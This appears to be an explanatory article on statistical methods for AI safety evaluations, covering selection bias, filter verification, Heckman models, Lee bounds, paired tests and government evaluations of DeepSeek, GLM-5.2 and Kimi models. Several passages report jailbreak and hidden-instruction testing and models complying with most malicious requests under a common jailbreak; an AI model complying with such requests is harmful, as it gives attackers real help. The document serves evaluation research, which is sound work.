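doubly robust rate = (1 ÷ N) × sum of [m + (R ÷ π) × (Y − m)]

The first term averages the predictions, and the second uses the labelled cases to correct that average. Suppose an automated judge labels 15% of 1,000 answers harmful. People read a random 100 of those 1,000 answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged six harmless answers and missed two harmful ones. The judge's rate in that sample is four percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 11%.

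The estimator is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. If the probabilities are right, the second term averages Y − m over the whole population, and its −m cancels the m in the first term, leaving the average of Y. If the predictions are right on average for each kind of case, Y − m averages to zero within each kind, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased.

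When an evaluator chooses at random which answers people will read, the probabilities are known, so the judge doesn't have to be accurate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this to calculate how many human reviews a study needs. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If people read a random fraction π of N judged answers, the requirement is

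1 ÷ n* = (1 ÷ N) × [1 + (1 − π) ÷ π × (1 − R²)]

With n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, people need to read about 65 of 2,000 judged answers. They would need to read at least 60 even if the number of judged answers were unlimited. If the judge's ratings are unrelated to people's ratings, using the judge saves no work. Overestimating R² makes the study too small.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges that were biased, made correlated errors, or failed together on about 8% of cases. The method's intervals remained valid in all three tests because people audited a random sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the judge's true and false positive rates from a small human-labelled sample and uses them to correct a much larger set of verdicts.

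The probabilities are much less certain when nobody set them deliberately. *RAW* (2026) applies a doubly robust estimator to logs of deployed chat models to estimate the effect of refusing rather than answering. It adjusts for the text of the user's first message and a moderation score. If something else strongly influences refusals, the estimate could in principle have the wrong sign, and the method can't detect this from the logs.

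### Verification bias

Companies often review every answer a filter flags but only a few of those it passes, which makes the filter look more sensitive than it is. Suppose a filter flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and reviewers check all 100 and a random 90 of the other 900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Reviewed | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Found harmful | 80 | 9 | 89 |
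| Estimated harmful, all answers | 80 | 90 | 170 |

Among the reviewed answers, the filter caught 80 of the 89 harmful ones, an apparent sensitivity of 90%. But reviewers read only a tenth of the unflagged answers, so the nine harmful ones they found represent about 90. The corrected sensitivity is 47% (80 of 170), and the estimated harmful rate is 17% (170 of 1,000). The correction also lowers the estimated false alarm rate from 20% (20 of 101 harmless answers) to 2.4% (20 of 830).

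Doctors call this verification bias, because patients with a positive test are more likely to have the biopsy or other procedure that verifies the result. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the correction in 1983. Here it is inverse probability weighting, with a weight of 1 for flagged cases and 10 for unflagged ones. The result is imprecise because the sample of 90 contained only nine harmful answers. Allowing for chance in that sample, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 33% to 62%.

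The correction assumes that, among unflagged answers, the chance of review doesn't depend on whether the answer is harmful. If reviewers had read the 90 unflagged answers because users complained about them, the true sensitivity could range from 9%, if all 810 unread answers were harmful, to 90%, if none were. The correction also can't be used when reviewers read no unflagged answers, as in the data of *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

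*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to monitor a model that screens Pinterest posts for low quality. People review the posts the model escalates and audit a sample of those it passes. The system logs each post's chance of being audited, and Gao and colleagues estimate the miss rate by weighting each audited post by the inverse of that chance. They cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it if the posts with capped weights are unusual. At launch, the model passed 42% of the posts it handled, with an estimated miss rate of 13.2%. The paper also warns that retraining the model on whatever labels are available could reinforce its blind spots.

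### Selection on features nobody recorded

All of these corrections assume that the recorded features account for the selection. But a filter may respond to something in an answer that the evaluator didn't record. If that is also related to harm, two answers with identical recorded features can differ in their chance of release because one is more harmful, so weighting by those features can't remove the bias.

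The economist James Tobin developed a model for one such case in 1958. In surveys of spending on durable goods, many households had bought nothing. Tobin assumed that each household has an underlying inclination to spend, which the data show only when it is above zero. A safety log that stores severity scores above 3 and records all others as "3 or less" has the same structure. The same quantity, severity, determines both whether the log shows an exact score and what that score is.

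Tobin's model doesn't fit filters well, because a filter acts on its own score and not on the severity a judge would assign. James Heckman's model, published in the 1970s, has separate equations for selection and outcome. Heckman studied women's wages, which are known only for employed women. If women who could earn more are also more likely to work for reasons missing from the data, the wages of employed women overstate what women without jobs could earn.

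For a filter, the two equations are

- selection equation: the filter releases an answer if c + u > 0
- outcome equation: severity = b + ε, known only for released answers

Here c and b depend on recorded features, while u and ε stand for everything else. The model assumes that u and ε jointly follow a normal distribution with means of zero, standard deviations of 1 and σ, and a correlation of ρ. On average, ε then equals ρσ times u. For released answers, u is above −c, and the average of a standard normal variable above −c is φ(c) ÷ Φ(c), where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. Therefore

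average severity of released answers = b + ρσ × φ(c) ÷ Φ(c)

Φ(c) is also the probability that the filter releases an answer. The table shows the correction term for ρ = −0.5 and σ = 2 points on a severity scale. The correlation ρ is negative because unrecorded features that make an answer worse also make the filter more likely to block it.

| Chance of release | φ(c) ÷ Φ(c) | Released answers look milder by |
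|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.8 points |

In Heckman's two-step method, an analyst first uses all cases, including blocked ones, to estimate each case's chance of release and calculate φ ÷ Φ. The analyst then regresses the severity of the released answers on the recorded features and this ratio, whose coefficient estimates ρσ. The maximum-likelihood version fits the release and severity equations at the same time.

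Safety verdicts are usually yes or no, and adding φ ÷ Φ to a model of such outcomes doesn't give the right correction. Wynand van de Ven and Bernard van Praag published a suitable version in 1981. In their model, an answer is harmful if b + ε is above zero, with σ set to 1, and the analyst fits the joint probability that an answer is harmful and released. If half of all answers are harmful, the filter releases half and ρ is −0.5, one third of the released answers are harmful. A model that gives harmful answers a third of the time, behind a filter whose blocks are unrelated to harm, would produce the same share of harmful answers among those released.

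To distinguish these cases, the analyst needs a variable that affects release but not harmfulness, which economists call an instrument. Without one, φ ÷ Φ is a function of features already in the outcome equation and is close to a straight line over much of its range. The estimate then depends on the exact shape of the assumed bell curve, which nobody can check for the blocked answers.

### Would a random filter threshold work?

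An evaluator could create an instrument by randomly setting the filter to strict, medium or loose for each request. In the example above, where half of the model's answers are harmful and ρ is −0.5, this would give the following results.

| Threshold | Answers released | Harmful share of released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 33% |
| Medium | 70% | 40% |
| Loose | 90% | 46% |
| Filter off | 100% | 50% |

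If the filter's blocks were unrelated to harm, the harmful share would be the same in every row. The rise from 33% to 46% shows that blocking and harm are correlated, and the model uses this correlation to estimate the 50% harmful share the evaluator would see with the filter off.

The threshold is a valid instrument for a fixed list of single requests, because it can't change what the model would write in response. It may not be valid in a conversation, where a user or attack program can rephrase after a block, or for an agent, which may change its plan after a blocked action. With streamed answers, the threshold changes how much text the judge sees. The evaluator should therefore use single requests and judge complete answers.

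Even then, the filter blocks 10% of answers at the loosest setting, and Heckman's model relies on the assumed bell curve to estimate the rate among those. Worst-case bounds from that setting's data alone put the bare-model rate between 42% and 52% without assuming a curve. Heckman's model therefore adds little if the loosest threshold releases nearly all answers, and its result depends heavily on the assumed curve if the threshold releases far fewer.

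If the evaluator can also see the filter's score, Heckman's model is unnecessary for most answers. Release depends only on the recorded score and a random threshold, so the evaluator can calculate each answer's chance of release and weight the released answers by its inverse. This cannot account for answers that score above every threshold, because they are never released. The random threshold is most useful as an instrument for an outside evaluator, such as an Azure customer, who can change the threshold but not see the score.

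*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) suggests other possible instruments, such as deliberate randomness in data collection or the identity of the annotator. If an evaluator assigns answers to judges at random, a judge's tendency to decline would affect which verdicts are missing. But judges who decline more often may also give stricter verdicts. In that case, the judge's identity also affects the recorded outcome, so it is not a valid instrument.

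A developer can usually avoid these problems by switching the filter off in a test environment, or by logging its decisions while the evaluators save every answer. Luo, Deng and colleagues could calculate the bare-model, system and answered-only rates because they had the bare model's answer to every request. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* likewise calculates a new model's failure rate directly from its answers to sampled conversations. Outsiders can generate new answers to public prompts. OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a failure that occurs, on average, in three of every 100,000 conversations.

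### Two tests of the corrections

Weighting is easiest to check when the supposedly missing outcomes are in fact available, as they were in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026). Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Some studies measure it only on questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value in each, and checked whether the model's new answer changed as it should. They could do this for every problem, including those the model had first got wrong.

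Let A be 1 if the model responded properly to the change and C be 1 if its original answer was correct. The bias from keeping only correct answers is

Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

GLM-5.3 answered 515 of 1,000 problems correctly and responded properly to the change on 299 of those (58.1%). Over all 1,000 problems, it responded properly on 507 (50.7%), so counting only the problems it answered correctly biased the rate upward by 7.4 percentage points. Keeping only the prompts on which a screening model failed creates a bias of the same form.

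Pan and Pan then tried to recover the true rate from the correctly answered problems alone. They weighted each problem by the inverse of its probability of being answered correctly, given the number of operations that could be changed.

| Estimate for GLM-5.3 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Correctly answered problems, unweighted | 58.1% |
| Weighted, with a smooth curve for the chance of a correct answer | 56.4% |
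| Weighted, with a separate chance for each number of operations | 55.5% |
| All problems | 50.7% |

Weighting removed only 23% to 34% of the bias. The weights showed no sign of a problem. With the smooth curve, the largest weight was 3.83 and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515. Better records of difficulty might have removed more bias, but an analyst without the other 485 problems could not have known how much remained.

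The other three models with imperfect accuracy also had positive gaps, of 1.6 to 6.0 points, only one of which was statistically significant on its own. The study covers only arithmetic, and the model received each changed problem as a separate task. The faithfulness score is therefore partly a second test of arithmetic, so a correlation with accuracy is unsurprising. This limits what the study shows about faithfulness, but the test of the weights is still sound. Pan and Pan advise evaluators to use every case whenever they can observe the outcome.

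Howe tested Heckman's model on simulated data in which an unrecorded feature affected both selection and outcome, with a correlation as high as 0.9. Neural networks trained on the selected half of the cases produced 90% prediction intervals for new cases, which should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table shows how often the intervals did so for the kinds of case that selection had mostly excluded.

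| Method, with a correlation of 0.9 | Intervals containing the true value | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Ideal weights | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman two-step, with an instrument | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman two-step, without an instrument | 40.3% | 0.778 |

Howe weighted cases using their exact chance of selection given the recorded features, taken from the simulation, but this still did worse than no correction. When selection excludes most cases of a certain kind, the few that get through receive large weights. Those few also have the most unusual unrecorded features, so weighting gave the most influence to the least typical cases.

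The last row comes from a separate simulation without an instrument, in which uncorrected intervals contained the true value only 28.8% of the time. Heckman's two-step method improved on this a little, but its predictions were still badly wrong. The maximum-likelihood version's intervals contained the true value 84.7% of the time, but only because they were wider. Its average error was still 0.582, and it estimated the correlation as 0.14 instead of 0.9.

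The 88.9% is close to a best case, because the simulation drew its errors from the normal distribution that Heckman's model assumes. Howe also imposed selection on real data about house prices and wine. With an instrument, the two-step method had the best-calibrated intervals of any method that used only the selected data. But on the wine data, even a model trained on all the cases gave intervals that were too narrow.

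Howe also fitted Heckman's model, without an instrument, to records of which benchmark results machine-learning papers report. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimated correlation was exactly 1 or −1, a common sign that the data can't determine it. A safety evaluator who fits the model to old filter logs without an instrument should expect a similar problem.

### Shadow variables

An instrument affects whether an outcome is observed but not the outcome itself. A shadow variable is related to the outcome but, given the outcome and the recorded features, is unrelated to whether the outcome is observed. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong propose using language models to produce shadow variables in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026).

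For example, suppose people have judged 600 of 1,000 answers and found 120 harmful, and a cheap classifier has read all 1,000.

| | Flagged by classifier | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged harmful | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Judged harmless | 48 | 432 | 480 |
| Not judged | 170 | 230 | 400 |

Among the judged answers, the classifier flags 75% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. If the flag is a valid shadow variable, these rates also hold for the other 400. Let h be the number of harmful answers among them. Then

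0.75 × h + 0.10 × (400 − h) = 170

This gives h = 200 and an overall harmful rate of 32%. Leaving out the unjudged answers would give 20%. Weighting the judged answers by the classifier's flag would give about 25%, which assumes that flagged answers are equally likely to be harmful whether or not anyone judged them. The data are consistent with both 25% and 32%, so the evaluator has to decide which assumption is more plausible.

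A shadow variable doesn't have to be accurate, and even random noise meets the condition, although it adds no information. If the variable can't distinguish all the possible outcomes, as when a yes-or-no flag stands in for a five-point rating, the method gives a range instead of a single number. In tests with real customer-service conversations and partly simulated data, Chen and colleagues found that these ranges were about 89% narrower than those calculated without a shadow variable.

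The condition is most plausible when answers are unjudged for reasons unrelated to their content, such as a lack of reviewers, but then a simple weighted estimate would work equally well. It is less plausible when a judge declined to grade sensitive text, since the classifier may also make more errors on that text. If the false alarm rate among the unjudged answers were 20% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall from 32% to 28%. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate how much the range widens as the condition weakens. For requests blocked before the model answered, the classifier would have only the prompt as input, and its output would probably depend on many of the same words as the filter's.

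### Applications to AI safety so far

| Method | Closest published use | Used in AI safety evaluations? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by category of harm | Benchmarks of harmful requests | Yes |
| Importance sampling | Probability of harmful answers | Yes |
| Doubly robust estimation | Effects of refusals in chat logs | For refusals, not for harmful-answer rates |
| Sampling by risk score with inverse weights | Harmful posts on Pinterest | By analogy |
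| Correction for verification bias | Low-quality posts on Pinterest | By analogy |
| Heckman's model | Simulations and benchmark reporting | By analogy |
| Shadow variables | Customer-service ratings | By analogy |

The Pinterest methods should transfer easily to chatbot logs, because the evaluator controls which answers people review and can record each answer's probability of being selected. Heckman's model and shadow variables are much more speculative, because both depend on how a filter or judge treats answers whose outcomes are missing, and none of these studies tested that on a deployed AI system.

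## Comparing systems that answer different prompts

Comparing two systems adds a further problem, because systems with different safeguards answer different sets of prompts. Here, a system answers a prompt if its safeguards let the model's response through, even if that response is a refusal. Suppose an evaluator sends the same 100 harmful prompts to systems A and B. A answers 90 of them, 18 harmfully, and B answers 60, 6 harmfully. The answered-only rates (harmful answers divided by answered prompts) are 20% for A and 10% for B. However, B didn't answer at least 30 of the prompts that A answered, and those may have been the most likely to draw harmful answers. The difference in rates therefore depends on which prompts each system answers as well as how safely it answers them.

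### Truncation by death and principal strata

Medical researchers call the equivalent problem truncation by death. Suppose a trial of a drug for a severe illness measures patients' quality of life after a year, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the drug, 60 of 100 patients survive, with an average score of 70. With the drug, patients like those 60 score an average of 75, and 20 sicker patients also survive, with an average score of 35. The average among survivors is 65 with the drug and 70 without it. The drug appears to lower quality of life, even though it raised the scores of patients who would have survived anyway and saved 20 others.

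Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a general way to handle such problems in 2002. They group patients into principal strata by what would happen to them under each treatment. In the trial, some patients would survive either way, some only with the drug, and some only without it, while others would die either way. A patient's stratum doesn't depend on which treatment the patient gets, so a comparison within one stratum is fair. Only the patients who would survive either way have a quality of life to compare under both treatments.

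Prompts fall into the same kinds of strata: those that both systems answer, those that only one answers, and those that neither answers. The analogy is limited because a dead patient has no quality of life, while a model may have written an answer that the filter removed, or could write one if someone switched the filter off.

### Lee's trimming bounds

A doctor can't see which stratum a patient belongs to, because each patient gets only one treatment. In 2009, the economist David Lee published a way to set limits on a treatment's effect without knowing who belongs to which stratum. He was studying how Job Corps, an American training programme, affected wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and the training may change who has a job.

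To apply his method to the example, assume that A answers every prompt that B answers. Both systems then answer 60 prompts, only A answers another 30, and neither answers the remaining 10. B's harmful-answer rate on the 60 prompts both answer is 10%. A's rate on them is unknown, because the totals don't show how many of its 18 harmful answers came from those prompts.

Lee's method trims A's 90 answers to 60, the size of the shared set, in the two most extreme ways. If the 30 removed answers include all 18 harmful ones, none of the remaining 60 is harmful. If all 30 are harmless, 18 of the remaining 60 are harmful. A's rate on the shared prompts therefore lies between 0% and 30%, so A could be anywhere from 10 percentage points safer than B to 20 points more dangerous on those prompts.

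In general, let n be the number of prompts that A answers, x the number it answers harmfully, and s the number of shared prompts. Then

lowest possible rate = max(0, x − (n − s)) ÷ s

highest possible rate = min(x, s) ÷ s

By these formulas, A would certainly be the safer system on the shared prompts if it had given fewer than 6 harmful answers, and certainly the more dangerous one if it had given more than 36. Any total from 6 to 36, an answered-only rate of about 7% to 40%, doesn't settle which system is safer on those prompts.

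The assumption that A answers everything B does is reasonable if both use the same filter and B's has a stricter threshold, but it is hard to defend for products from two companies. Without it, the shared set could have as few as 50 prompts, and the rates on that set could range from 0% to 36% for A and from 0% to 12% for B.

Over all 100 prompts, A gives harmful answers to 18% and B to 6%. This comparison needs no bounds or assumption about overlap, and it is the right one for the harm that could reach users. It doesn't show which system's model is safer without safeguards. If we treat every blocked prompt as a missing outcome for the model, A's bare-model rate is between 18% and 28% and B's is between 6% and 46%.

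### Observing the shared prompts

An evaluator can send every prompt to both AI systems, whereas a doctor can't give both treatments to the same patient. This shows directly which prompts both systems answered and how harmful each answer was. The table gives three possible results, all consistent with the totals above.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's harmful answers on the 60 shared prompts | 0 | 6 | 18 |
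| A's harmful answers on the other 30 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| A's rate on the shared prompts | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| B's rate on the shared prompts | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The evaluator's log contains only one of these, so anyone who has the log can do without Lee's bounds. The bounds are useful to readers of a report that gives totals but not the results for individual prompts. Evaluators often have good reason to keep hazardous prompts secret, but they could still number the prompts and publish each system's result on each one without the prompt's text.

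The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared the costs of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini by averaging each model's cost over only the tasks that both had solved. Averaging over everything each model solved would have made a model look wasteful for solving a few hard, expensive tasks. On the shared tasks, DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The method leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers also pay for.

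In safety tests, a shared set also leaves out harmful answers to prompts that only one system answered. In Result 1, A gives no harmful answers to the shared prompts but gives 18 to prompts that B blocked. The shared set also depends on which systems are compared. If the evaluator adds a third system and keeps only the prompts that all three answered, the set shrinks, and the order of A and B may change even though neither system has changed. Evaluators should therefore report the rate over all prompts first, then use the shared-set rate to explain where the difference arises.

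### Answers that vary from run to run

Even with both systems' results for every prompt, a prompt's stratum can change between runs, because a system may answer it on one run and block it on the next. If two systems each answer a prompt half the time, independently, both will answer it in a quarter of paired runs. If the evaluator runs the prompt five times on each system and counts it as shared when each has answered at least once, it has a 94% chance of being counted. The shared set therefore depends on the number of runs. It is safer to fix that number in advance, keep every run in the denominator and average the results for each prompt.

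Random variation also makes identical systems disagree. If a system has a 30% chance of answering each prompt harmfully and an evaluator runs it twice, the two runs will differ on 42% of prompts on average (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Counting the prompts on which A and B differ therefore doesn't show whether the systems themselves differ. An evaluator can run A twice on the same prompts to estimate how much disagreement to expect from chance.

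Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B answer a given prompt harmfully. With N prompts drawn at random from a larger population and K independent runs of each prompt on each system, the estimated difference between the systems has the variance

[Var(a − b) + (E[a(1 − a)] + E[b(1 − b)]) ÷ K] ÷ N

Extra runs shrink only the part of the variance that is divided by K, while extra prompts shrink all of it. If Var(a − b) is 0.02 and the two averages add up to 0.16, then with 1,000 calls to each system, running 1,000 prompts once gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and running 100 prompts ten times gives 1.9 points. New prompts are therefore the better use of a fixed number of calls, unless the evaluator cares only about the prompts on the list, in which case the Var(a − b) term disappears.

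An evaluator comparing one model with and without an output filter can remove most of this variation by saving each answer from the bare model and passing the same text through the filter. Any change in the result is then due to the filter. This doesn't work for agents, which need separate runs because they may act differently after the filter blocks an output.

### A paired test with and without safeguards

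A fair comparison of two products tests each model twice, once without its safeguards and once with them. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 20% | 12% |

A's model is twice as likely as B's to answer harmfully, but A's safeguards block enough harmful answers to make its finished product slightly safer than B's. Someone worried about stolen weights should prefer B, while someone worried about what users can get today has a small reason to prefer A. An evaluator who tested A without safeguards and B with them would report 40% against 12%. Both figures would be correct, but they compare A's model with B's product, so the difference between them doesn't show how the two models or the two products compare.

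Running both models again behind the same filter would show how much of the difference between the products comes from their filters. The shared filter has to be one that reads text, because a filter that depends on one model's internal activations can't be moved to another model.

All four runs should use the same prompts, the same number of attempts and the same judge, and the denominator should count every prompt sent. A flow diagram for each run would account for the missing outcomes. These conditions are easy to break between reports. CAISI warned that the censorship scores in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, were not directly comparable with those in its DeepSeek report because it had since added questions.

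The evaluator should also settle the list of tests before seeing any results. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which CAISI says it committed to beforehand, V4 Pro was about level with the eight-month-old GPT-5.

Choosing the strongest attack for each model can also inflate the measured success rate if the same cases are used to choose the attack and to score it. For its tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes picking the best of 31 public attacks on one set of cases and measuring its success on another. For malicious cybersecurity requests, it took the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model and describes no such split. If all 30 jailbreaks had a true success rate of 20% and succeeded independently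 on a set of 30 requests, the best of them would score about 36% on average. Real jailbreaks tend to succeed on the same requests, which makes the inflation smaller. It would affect most of the tested models in the same direction, but would hardly affect a model that never complies.

Because both systems receive the same prompts, the analysis should be paired. Suppose that of 1,000 prompts, 80 draw harmful answers from both systems, 30 only from A, 10 only from B and 880 from neither. The rates are 11% and 9%. The 960 prompts on which the systems agree say nothing about which is safer, so the evidence lies in the other 40. The standard error of the difference is

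√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.63 percentage points

This gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 3.2 points. An analyst who treated the two runs as unrelated samples would get an interval from −0.6 to 4.6 points and might conclude that the systems don't differ. By McNemar's test, the corresponding significance test, the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 is about 0.2%.

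### When outsiders can't reach the bare model

An outside evaluator can fill in only part of the four-way table. Anyone can run an open-weight model without safeguards and then add a filter to it. With a closed model, outsiders can test only what the provider serves, including any safeguards the provider doesn't let them turn off. An evaluator might therefore test each model in the form that is easiest to obtain, and end up comparing bare open-weight models with closed systems.

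If the safeguards only block answers and never substitute others, an evaluator can bound the bare model's rate of harmful answers by assuming that either none or all of the blocked prompts would have produced one. Suppose a closed system gives harmful answers to 8% of prompts. If its filters blocked 5% of prompts, the bare model's rate is between 8% and 13%, and the mismatch in answered prompts hardly matters. If they blocked 60%, the rate could be as high as 68%. An evaluator can calculate these bounds only if the API distinguishes a filter's block from a refusal written by the model, and some APIs don't.

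Comparing deployed systems with each other avoids the mismatch, but evaluators must then choose which deployment of an open-weight model to test. Hosting companies serve the same model with different filters or none, so it has no single system rate.

### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI, which is part of NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports the results of a test in which the evaluators applied a common jailbreak to openly malicious requests. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them, and the American reference models complied with 8%.

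The 86-point gap may partly reflect how CAISI served each model, which the announcement doesn't describe. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran all the models from local copies of their weights. That is doubtful for GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic have not released. In 2026, CAISI ran Chinese open-weight models on its own servers and reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs. If it did the same in 2025, the 8% may include the effect of the providers' filters, while the 94% does not. But this is a guess from later practice, and the announcement doesn't establish that CAISI served the models differently.

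Without filters, the American models would have been as vulnerable as R1-0528 only if the filters had stopped about 91% of their harmful answers (1 − 8 ÷ 94) and blocked at least 86% of all requests. If the evaluators logged fewer blocks than that, the American models were safer than R1-0528 even without filters.

The American open-weight model, gpt-oss, allows a more direct check because anyone can run it without a provider's filters. CAISI's full report states that DeepSeek's models assisted with most of the malicious requests when the evaluators used a well-known jailbreaking technique, and that gpt-oss did not. If CAISI ran gpt-oss without filters, then filters can't explain the difference between it and DeepSeek's models, and at least part of the 86-point gap reflects how the developers trained their models.

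In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a political hit piece and complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. In fact, CAISI included gpt-oss, which is open, though it left out better-known open families such as Llama and Mistral. Hartford, who makes models without the usual refusals, doesn't dispute that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, and attributes this to lower spending on safety training. The essay also advises anyone who builds a product on an open model to add a guard model that filters prompts and answers. A product built that way could have a much lower rate than 94%.

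The figures are therefore more useful for some decisions than for others. A comparison of a bare model with a filtered system would suit a company choosing between running R1-0528 itself with no added filter and buying access to an American model, because it would show how each behaves in the form the company would use. A company that plans to add its own filter to R1-0528 needs to test the two together. For users of DeepSeek's own app, the relevant system is the one DeepSeek serves, including any filters.

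In the announcement, the US commerce secretary said the report makes clear that "American AI dominates". But according to MeriTalk, CAISI wrote that the report does not claim that any model is superior in general, and that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

### Government evaluations in 2026

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is much more explicit about what it tested. It separates model-level safeguards, the refusals a model learned in training, from system-level safeguards such as classifiers. All the models kept their trained refusals, but the system-level safeguards varied with the purpose of the test.

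| | System-level safeguards off | System-level safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| American closed models | Capability tests | Safeguard and security tests |
| Chinese open-weight models | All tests | Not tested |

Switching the safeguards off makes the comparison fair for capability tests, because a blocked task would otherwise look like a failure of ability. The safeguard tests, however, compare American systems with Chinese models that have no system-level safeguards. CAISI explains that this matches how people would use each model, since someone who hosts GLM-5.2 gets no classifier with it. CAISI also warns that tests through the Chinese developers' own APIs might give different results, especially on safeguards.

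GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, but readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the American companies' classifiers and how much from training. In its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards. Running the biology questions on those versions too would have separated the effects of the classifiers from those of training.

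GLM-5.2 refused most cybersecurity requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and a jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop software exploits as an agent. A single attack success rate for "cyber misuse" would therefore depend heavily on the mix of these two kinds of request.

Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) again compared an open-weight model with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were off. On an exploit-development benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In CAISI's earlier assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a benchmark of the same name, with a margin of 0.9 points. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference, so it is safer to compare scores within one report where possible.

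### Reporting results before and after mitigation

The research organisation FAR.AI has argued that developers should routinely publish evaluations from both before and after mitigation. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first kind measures what a model can do without safety measures, while the second tests whether those measures work. A model may look safe after mitigation only because it knows little, in which case the result doesn't show whether the same safeguards would hold for a more capable successor. If a developer publishes only the good result after mitigation, outsiders can't judge how bad a theft of the weights or a new jailbreak would be.

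Bowen and colleagues use "before mitigation" to mean before any safety intervention, including refusal training. A bare model has usually already had that training. A complete report would therefore give three results: before refusal training, after it, and with the whole deployed system in place. The paired test described earlier has a column for each of the last two.

Bowen and colleagues illustrate their case with four models. They measured each model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions on potentially dangerous chemistry. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and recorded how often each model complied.

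| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 would have looked similar on a test of knowledge alone. A test of only compliance would not have distinguished o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though the theft of o1's weights would matter more than the theft of Gemini's. Bowen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was a serious concern, using thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary.

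The example supports the reasoning better than it supports conclusions about the models. Bowen and colleagues had no access to any model before mitigation, so they used questions mild enough not to set off the safety filters and treated the scores as a substitute for pre-mitigation scores. Both columns therefore describe models after mitigation. A model that can answer multiple-choice questions correctly may also be unable to help build a weapon.

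They found that few developers published results from both before and after mitigation. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results after mitigation, and Google reported only results after mitigation for Gemini 1.5. They found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1.

That last finding soon went out of date. DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, has a supplementary safety report with results both with and without the company's external risk-control system. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes close to providing the same comparison, although Mythos 5 keeps some of the safeguards.

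Many released models have no published safety result. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a Reuters report on a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nine leading Chinese developers released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and only 9 had one by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. The 857 models probably also include many minor variants, so the share of widely used models with a published result could be higher or lower than 3.6%.

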